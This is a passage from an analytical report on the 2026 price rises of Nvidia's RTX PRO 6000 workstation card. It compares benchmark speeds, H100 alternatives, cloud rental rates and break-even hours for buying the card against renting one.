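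The $17,999 price comes from one US reseller, SHI Government Solutions, though TechRadar treats it as the card's MSRP. It is 58% above the Chinese price for the same card and, per gigabyte of memory, 29% above the price of the RTX PRO 6000. Few people would pay it if they could get an RTX PRO 6000, with more memory, more cores and higher bandwidth, for $2,000 less. Either the RTX PRO 6000 was no longer available at $16,000 in November, or SHI's price was too high to attract many buyers. Like Connection's listing of the RTX PRO 6000 in 2025, SHI's was a single reseller's price for a new card. Customers in China were not due to receive even samples until December.

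The Chinese price is also odd if Nvidia charges as much as it can. Customers ordered at least twice as many cards as Nvidia could make, so it could have raised the price until some dropped out. Instead it seems to have kept the price at about $11,400 and warned customers that most would receive only a fraction of their order. Nvidia may have agreed on the price before it knew how many cards they wanted, or it may value its relationship with large customers more than the extra profit. People who buy a single RTX PRO 6000 from Nvidia's online store don't have that influence over the price.

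### Evidence of demand before August

The main reports of scarcity all came after Nvidia had raised the price of the RTX PRO 6000:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 13 June | Nvidia raises the RTX PRO 6000 to $13,250 |
| By 13 August | Nvidia raises it to $16,000 |
| 14 September | The press reports the new RTX PRO 5500 |
| 27 September | The Information reports that China is asking companies for their purchase plans |
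| 10 October | Leakers claim that Nvidia is diverting GB202 chips from the RTX 5090 |
| 20 October | Reuters reports orders for over six million RTX PRO 5500s |
| 4 November | Bloomberg reports that about 1% will arrive within months |

Nvidia knew its own plans long before they were reported. It must have been working on the RTX PRO 5500 during the summer, and it could have raised the price of the RTX PRO 6000 because it expected strong Chinese demand. But no report places any of the orders before August. China's ministry was still collecting purchase plans in late September, and Chinese customers had shown little interest in the similar RTX 6000D a year before. This explanation is even less plausible for the June increase, which was larger than the August one and came three months before the RTX PRO 5500 appeared.

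Demand in China for other Nvidia chips was already high. Companies there had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to the think tank IFP. IFP argues that H200 exports use manufacturing capacity that Nvidia could use for better chips. It estimates that each H200 reduces production of the B200, a newer data-center chip, by 1.7 times the H200's processing performance. The same could be true of GB202, but IFP's estimate doesn't cover it. Demand for the H200 is also only loosely related to demand for a workstation card.

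The RTX 6000D is a closer comparison because it uses GB202. Kwon reports that its price in China doubled after Nvidia stopped making it, but doesn't say when. An increase before August would suggest that Chinese buyers were already competing for GB202 cards when Nvidia raised the price of the RTX PRO 6000, although the price of a discontinued card can also rise simply because there are no new ones.

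The strongest evidence of earlier scarcity comes from the US market. Nvidia ran out of the RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition in May, before either price increase. By August the RTX 5090 cost about two and a half times its launch price, and higher memory costs explained only a small part of that. Both facts suggest that demand for GB202 cards exceeded Nvidia's supply before the RTX PRO 5500 existed.

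The reports don't show whether the cause was high demand or low production. GDDR7 orders had not surged by July, which suggests low production, but Nvidia doesn't publish figures that would settle the question.

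## Performance tests, rental rates and the choice facing a buyer

Renting an RTX PRO 6000 has become much cheaper relative to buying one. The median rent was $3.03 an hour in November 2026. At that rate, a buyer who pays $16,000 has to use the card for about 5,400 hours before buying costs less than renting, compared with 2,900 hours at the 2025 price of $8,565. The card still runs large models quickly, but fewer people now have enough work to justify buying one.

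The rental rates come from a survey of nine cloud companies in *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Pricing (November 2026)* (Peterson, 2026). The survey also gives purchase prices for 9 November, later than the September price in the section on price listings. Nvidia still listed the card at $16,000, up 21% since June, while Newegg sold it from $16,399, up 36%, and B&H asked $19,999, up 50%. Peterson writes for Thunder Compute, which rents out competing H100 chips, so the article's advice to rent an H100 is partly advertising.

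### Speed for one user

Reading a model's parameters for each token takes longer than the arithmetic, so bandwidth sets an upper limit on speed for a single user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model in memory

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to this limit in *Where Does the Energy Go?*. They ran Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits on two Server Edition cards. The model takes up 54GB and the two cards can together read 3,194GB a second, so the limit is 59 tokens a second. The cards produced about 48 tokens a second when given one maths problem at a time, or 81% of the limit.

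The same test shows that processing power was not the bottleneck. Capping each card at 400W instead of 600W did not change the speed. At 300W, which is below the 400–600W range that Nvidia specifies for the Server Edition, the speed fell by a factor of 3.1. The 300W Max-Q is not necessarily as slow, since Nvidia designed that card for the lower power.

The RTX 5090 has the same memory bandwidth as the RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition, so it should be about as fast with any model that fits on both. *Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) measured 92 tokens a second on an RTX 5090 with an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, which is 82% of the 112 that the bandwidth allows. At 4 bits the speed rose only to 151, although the model was a quarter of the size. Other work, such as converting the 4-bit numbers and starting each calculation, takes up a larger share of the time when the model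 is small.

Mixture-of-experts models read much less from memory because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion. Pulsed Media's *NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 (Blackwell)*, a page on a hosting company's wiki, gives 252 tokens a second for this model on one RTX PRO 6000 and 34 for the conventional Llama 3.3 70B, both at about 4 bits. All of Qwen3's 30 billion parameters still have to fit in memory, so such models make capacity more valuable relative to bandwidth.

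A model runs much more slowly when it doesn't fit in the graphics card's memory. Javat and Kazakov found that moving part of a large model from an RTX 5090 into the computer's main memory cut its speed by over 90%. The link to main memory carries at most about 64GB a second, so reading 10GB over it takes at least about 0.16 seconds. That is almost nine times as long as the RTX 5090 needs to read all 32GB of its own memory.

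The RTX PRO 6000 has the same problem with bigger models. Pulsed Media lists 2.7 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 405B, which needs slightly more than the card's 96GB of memory even at 2 bits per parameter.

### Many users at once, and the H100

A card that serves many users can read the parameters once and apply them to everyone's text, which is called batching. Luo and colleagues' two cards produced 1,494 tokens a second when 16 requests arrived every second, 31 times as many as for a single user. (The paper says that the cards handled up to about 20 requests at a time. That seems too low, because each user would then have received 75 tokens a second, more than the memory allows.)

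With enough users, processing power matters more than bandwidth, and the RTX PRO 6000 can compete with more expensive chips. The usual comparison is with the H100, a data-center chip from the generation before Blackwell. It has 80GB of HBM, and its fastest version, the H100 SXM, has a bandwidth of 3,350 GB/s, almost twice that of the RTX PRO 6000.

*RTX PRO 6000 vs Datacenter GPUs* (Trifonov, 2025) compared the Workstation Edition with the H100 SXM in November 2025. Each system handled 256 or 512 requests at once, each with a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer. The costs in the table are based on Runpod's rental rates at the time, which were $2.09 an hour for the RTX PRO 6000 and $2.69 for the H100.

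| Model and set-up | Speed of the H100 relative to the RTX PRO 6000 | RTX PRO 6000, per million tokens | H100, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, 4-bit, one card | 0.95 times | $0.18 | $0.25 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 4-bit, a copy on each of eight cards | 1.2 times | $0.30 | $0.31 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, 4-bit, eight cards | 1.3 times | $1.03 | $1.01 |
| GLM-4.6, 8-bit, one copy split across eight cards | 2.9 times | $1.72 | $0.76 |

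On a single card, the RTX PRO 6000 processed 3,140 tokens a second and the H100 processed 2,987. These figures seem to include prompt tokens as well as generated ones. For GLM-4.6, the logged rate was 1,349 generated tokens a second, and the cost of $1.72 is correct only if prompt tokens are also counted.

Splitting a model across cards favors the H100, because the cards have to exchange intermediate results for every token. H100s do this over NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips, at up to 900 GB/s. The RTX PRO 6000 has no NVLink, so it uses the computer's expansion slots, which are about seven times slower.

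Trifonov expected the card to do well on models that fit on one card, partly because of its FP4 circuits. But the model used AWQ, a 4-bit format that stores whole numbers and doesn't use those circuits. The larger memory is a more likely advantage, since it leaves room for more requests at once. Trifonov's company, CloudRift, rents out the RTX PRO 6000, so it benefits from a good result, but it published the code and the raw data.

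Another test, by the hosting company Database Mart, put the RTX PRO 6000 ahead of the H100. With 300 simultaneous requests, it was 12% faster on a 32-billion-parameter model, 7% faster on a 14-billion one and 52% faster on an 8-billion one. The last figure is doubtful because the H100 was also slower than its predecessor, the A100, on that model. Something other than the chip was probably slowing the H100.

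Software can make as much difference as hardware. Joshua8 AI's *vLLM v0.16.0 Delivers Up to 20% Higher Throughput on Blackwell GPUs* reports that a new version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, made the RTX PRO 6000 20% faster with 128 simultaneous requests. The card reached nearly 7,900 tokens a second on a 4-bit mixture-of-experts model. Since a software update can change speed by 20%, a 5% lead over the H100 means the two are about equally fast.

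### Nvidia's claim of three times the price-performance

In August 2025 Nvidia (2025) claimed that its language model Llama Nemotron Super had "up to 3x price performance" on one RTX PRO 6000 compared with H100s. Price-performance is speed divided by price. The press release doesn't give the speeds, the number of users or the prices, or specify whether the comparison uses purchase prices or rents.

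The RTX PRO 6000 ran the model in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, while the H100 ran it in FP8, an 8-bit format. The 4-bit version takes up about half as much memory, so generating each token requires reading about half as much data from memory. The H100 has no FP4 circuits, but Trifonov's test shows that it can run 4-bit models in other formats. The RTX PRO 6000's advantage would probably have been smaller if both chips had run 4-bit versions.

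If Nvidia used a purchase price of about $8,565 and nothing else has changed, the increase to $16,000 alone reduces the advantage to about 1.6:

3 × $8,565 ÷ $16,000 ≈ 1.6

The threefold figure was plausible for purchase prices in 2025. Trifonov put the RTX PRO 6000 at about $10,000 and the H100 at about $30,000, so if the cards were equally fast, the RTX PRO 6000 would have offered three times the performance per dollar. The next table combines Trifonov's speeds with these prices. A value above 1 means that the RTX PRO 6000 offers more performance per dollar.

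| Test | RTX PRO 6000 at $10,000 | RTX PRO 6000 at $16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, one card | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, eight cards | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| GLM-4.6, eight cards | 1.0 | 0.6 |

For the largest model, the two cards were about equal in value before the price increase, and the H100 is now clearly better. For a model that fits on one card, the RTX PRO 6000 is still about twice as good a value, though this depends on the price of the H100. Peterson gives $24,000 to $45,000 for a new H100 PCIe, a slower version. If the H100 in Trifonov's test cost that much, the RTX PRO 6000 would be 1.6 to 3.0 times as good a value for such a model. The table also leaves out the cost of the server, which is likely to be higher for H100s.

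At Runpod's 2025 rents, the RTX PRO 6000 processed about 1.35 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100 on the one-card model, so renters never had a threefold advantage. In November 2026, Thunder Compute charged $3.20 for an H100. Compared with an H100 at that price, the RTX PRO 6000 still processed 1.35 times as many tokens per dollar at Runpod's new rent of $2.49, but only 1.1 times as many at the median rent of $3.03.

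### Alternatives to the card

The last column of this table shows the speeds the bandwidth formula gives for a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, which takes up 70GB. Real speeds would be lower.

| Hardware | Memory | Bandwidth | Price | Limit for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96GB | 1,792 GB/s | $16,000 | 26 tokens/s |
| Three RTX 5090s | 3 × 32GB | 1,792 GB/s each | $14,700 in August 2026, about $27,000 in autumn | 26–77 tokens/s |
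| H100 PCIe | 80GB | 2,000 GB/s | $24,000–45,000 | 29 tokens/s |
| Mac Studio with M3 Ultra | 96GB, up to 512GB | 819 GB/s | $3,999 at launch in 2025 | 12 tokens/s |
| DGX Spark | 128GB | 273 GB/s | $3,999 at launch in 2025 | 4 tokens/s |

The launch prices of the last two machines predate the worst of the memory shortage, so they are probably too low for late 2026. Both prices are for a complete computer, whereas the graphics cards must be installed in one.

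**Several RTX 5090s.** In August, three RTX 5090s cost 8% less than one RTX PRO 6000. By autumn, when an RTX 5090 sold for around $9,000, they cost 69% more. Three cards are fastest when they all work on each token at once, but they must then keep exchanging results. If each handles its own part of the model in turn, the limit on speed is the same as for one card. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a guide for small firms, recorded lower throughput with two RTX 5090s than with one when handling 32 simultaneous requests, at 1,176 tokens a second compared with 1,304.

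One RTX 5090 is a much better choice for a model that fits in 32GB, but preparing a model can take more memory than running it. Javat and Kazakov could not convert an 8-billion-parameter model to NVFP4 on their RTX 5090 because the conversion needed more than 32GB, so they had to use models that Nvidia had already converted.

For small models, even an RTX 5090 is more than most people need. In February, La Fabrique AI's *Blackwell GPUs for Local LLMs* (2026) compared the RTX PRO 6000 with a $950 RTX 5070 Ti. The cheaper card produced 4 to 7 times as many tokens per dollar, and the article recommends it for models with fewer than 12 billion parameters. The gap must have widened since, because the RTX 5070 Ti's price had risen only about 10% by August.

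**AMD and Intel workstation cards.** AMD's Radeon PRO cards have at most 48GB, according to Peterson, so a 70-billion-parameter model fits on one at 4 bits but not at 8. Intel's cards have even less memory, but IT-Online reported in 2026 that four Arc Pro B70s have 128GB in total and can run models with 120 billion parameters. That is more memory than one RTX PRO 6000 has, but the software has to divide the model among the four cards.

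Intel (2025) claimed that its older Arc Pro B60 had up to 1.25 times the performance per dollar of the RTX PRO 6000 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. If the RTX PRO 6000 cost $8,565 in that comparison and Intel's price hasn't changed, that figure would now be about 2.3 times. But a model this small doesn't need the RTX PRO 6000's 96GB of memory, so the test is weak evidence of how the cards compare on the jobs people buy it for.

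**Shared-memory machines.** The processor and graphics chip in a Mac Studio or DGX Spark share one pool of memory, which can hold large models but is much slower than GDDR7. Javat and Kazakov fitted an 80-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on a Mac Studio-class M3 Ultra chip with 96GB of memory. The RTX 5090 was 70% faster than the M3 Ultra on a model small enough to fit on both, at 265 tokens a second against 155, but the M3 Ultra produced up to 23 times as many tokens for the same energy.

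The DGX Spark has more memory than an RTX PRO 6000 but less than a sixth of its bandwidth. *SiliconBench* (2026) measured 119 tokens a second for one user on a model with just 0.6 billion parameters, using the program llama.cpp.

These machines suit someone who works alone, wants to try large models and doesn't mind waiting. They are a poor choice for a team that needs quick answers from a conventional 70-billion-parameter model. An RTX PRO 6000 or an H100 is better for that. The H100 is the only option in the table for a model that has to run quickly across eight chips, and its NVLink connection also makes it more suitable for training large models.

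### Rental rates in 2026

Published rents rose much less than the card's price, although they come from different providers and aren't always comparable.

| Date | Provider or sample | Rent per card-hour |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Runpod | $2.09 |
| 11 March 2026 | Average of 69 offers | $2.14 |
| 2 June 2026 | Offers on Vast.ai | $1.34–2.00 |
| 2 June 2026 | DataCrunch | $1.89 |
| 5 August 2026 | Mean of nine providers | $3.19 |
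| 9 November 2026 | Mean of the same nine providers | $3.27 |

The March figure comes from GPU Hunt and the June figures from GPU Cloud Prices' *Cheapest RTX PRO 6000 cloud GPU prices*. The jump between June and August is misleading. Peterson's nine providers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which charge far more than small companies, while GPU Hunt's average includes offers for under two cents an hour that the provider can interrupt at any time.

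Rents from the same provider are more informative. Runpod charged $2.09 in November 2025 and still charged that in early October 2026, about two months after the card's list price rose to $16,000. On 9 October it raised its rent by 19%, to $2.49. This was the only change in listed rent that Peterson recorded among the nine providers between August and November, and it accounts for about half of the small rise in the mean. On Vast.ai, a marketplace where individual owners set the rents, offers ranged from $1.38 to $2.24 in November, only slightly higher than in June.

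Rental companies probably bought many of their cards before the price increases, so their costs haven't risen as much as a new buyer's. Competition from the H100 also limits what they can charge. Few customers would pay $4 for an RTX PRO 6000 if an H100 at $3.20 did the same job, unless they needed the extra 16GB or already used the rental company's other services.

Some offers may be cheaper than those in Peterson's survey. Lium's *Rent RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition GPUs by the Hour* lists the card at $1.65 to $1.89 an hour, and Hydra Host's *NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell* lists it at $1.20 as part of an eight-card server, though both pages are undated. Google rents out an eighth of a card for $0.56 an hour, which is useful for small models.

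### How many hours it takes to break even

Break-even hours are the purchase price divided by what the owner saves each hour:

break-even hours = purchase price ÷ (hourly rent − hourly electricity)

A card that draws 600W costs $0.09 an hour to run if electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. If renting costs $1.80 an hour, an owner saves $1.71 an hour, so the break-even point rises from about 5,000 hours at a purchase price of $8,565 to about 9,400 hours at $16,000. Nebius charged $1.80 an hour in November 2026. The table also uses Peterson's other rents.

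| Provider and rent | Hours at $8,565 | Hours at $16,000 | Years at $16,000 and 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai, $1.72 | 5,300 | 9,800 | 4.7 |
| Nebius, $1.80 | 5,000 | 9,400 | 4.5 |
| Runpod, $2.49 | 3,600 | 6,700 | 3.2 |
| Median, $3.03 | 2,900 | 5,400 | 2.6 |
| AWS, $3.36 | 2,600 | 4,900 | 2.4 |
| Azure, $5.50 | 1,600 | 3,000 | 1.4 |

Buying a card for constant use breaks even with renting one at the median rate after about seven and a half months. At two hours of use a day, that takes about seven and a half years, and the card will probably be obsolete by then.

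The table uses the same rent for both prices, which slightly exaggerates the change. In November 2025, a buyer who paid $10,000 instead of renting from Runpod at $2.09 an hour broke even after 5,000 hours. With Runpod's new rent and a price of $16,000, breaking even takes 6,700 hours, a third longer.

Electricity hardly affects the result. Luo and colleagues' whole server drew about 1,400W with two cards, or 700W per card, which costs about $0.11 an hour. Even if electricity cost $0.18 an hour, the break-even point at the median rent would rise by only 3%. The rest of the computer matters more, since a rental includes it. A buyer who also has to spend $4,000 on a workstation needs about 6,800 hours to break even at the median rent, instead of 5,400.

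#### Resale value

An owner can sell the card afterwards, so its net cost is the purchase price minus the resale value. At the median rent, the break-even point falls to 2,700 hours if a $16,000 card resells for half its price, or 4,100 hours if it resells for a quarter.

Cards bought in 2025 have held their value unusually well. Peterson found used and refurbished ones listed at $17,464 to $30,895, more than Nvidia charges for a new one. These are asking prices from a small number of offers, and the cards may not have sold. Still, a buyer who paid $8,565 in 2025 could sell the card for $12,000, so their only expense would have been electricity.

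That is unlikely to happen again to someone who pays $16,000. TrendForce expects memory prices to start falling in 2028, and Nvidia will presumably release a successor eventually. A buyer now also has more money at risk. If the card loses half its value, the buyer loses $8,000, compared with about $4,300 at the 2025 price.

#### Idle time

A renter can stop paying when there is no work. AWS charges by the second after the first minute, and Lium has no minimum. An owner has already paid for the idle hours, so only hours of use count towards breaking even.

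But a rented card can also sit idle while the customer is paying for it. Luo and colleagues measured this with a coding agent, a program in which a model writes code and then tests it. The two cards together drew around 800W while the model was writing and around 150W while the tests ran. Each task used about 3,000 kilojoules, which implies a duration of about 35 minutes at the server's average power. Renting two cards for that time at the median rate would cost about $3.60, while an owner would pay about 12 cents for electricity. This kind of work favors ownership if the agent runs for much of the day.

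A card is also underused when it serves one person at a time. Applying the median rent to Luo and colleagues' two cards gives very different costs for the same hardware and model:

| Load | Tokens per second | Rent per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One maths problem at a time | 48 | $35 |
| 1 request arriving per second | 401 | $4.20 |
| 4 requests per second | 1,158 | $1.45 |
| 16 requests per second | 1,494 | $1.13 |

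The difference is a factor of 31, although the first row comes from a different kind of task. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) found a similar range on H100s, where the cost per token changed by a factor of 17.5 to 36.3 depending only on how many requests arrived. A buyer comparing the RTX PRO 6000 with an online service that charges by the token should therefore use their expected load rather than the highest benchmark speed.

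### How buyers have responded

Rental companies also buy the card, and one of them, Runpod, raised its rental rate by 19% in October, about two months after the card's price rose to $16,000. Runpod may have been passing on the cost of new cards. But Peterson doesn't give a reason for the rental increase, and GB202 cards were becoming harder to find at the time, which could also have increased demand for rentals.

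On 7 September 2026, the German firm INGATE published *Memory Shortage Is Driving GPU Prices*, a post that uses the card as an example of how the memory market affects hardware prices. The post comments on the market but does not show that INGATE bought fewer cards.

Small labs were already finding cheaper ways to work. *Puro-2B* (August 2026) describes how one lab trained a 2-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090s with a budget of $5,090, less than a third of the price of one RTX PRO 6000. One of its cost calculations uses a local rent of 12,000 yuan a month for eight RTX 5090s, or about $0.31 per card-hour, a tenth of the median rent for an RTX PRO 6000. The project wasn't a response to the price increase, but RTX 5090s are an option for labs whose models fit in 32GB.

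Forum posts are weaker evidence, and some of the complaints are about software, not the price. In *Real-World Performance on 4x RTX PRO 6000 (SM120)*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user reports 50.5 tokens a second from four cards and calls other performance claims "inflated and misleading". The user had to use a slower method because the NVFP4 software did not work properly on this chip. This is one person's experience with a pre-release version of vLLM, and later versions may have fixed the problem. But NVFP4 is the format behind Nvidia's threefold claim, so a buyer counting on that speed should rent a card for a few hours and test it first.
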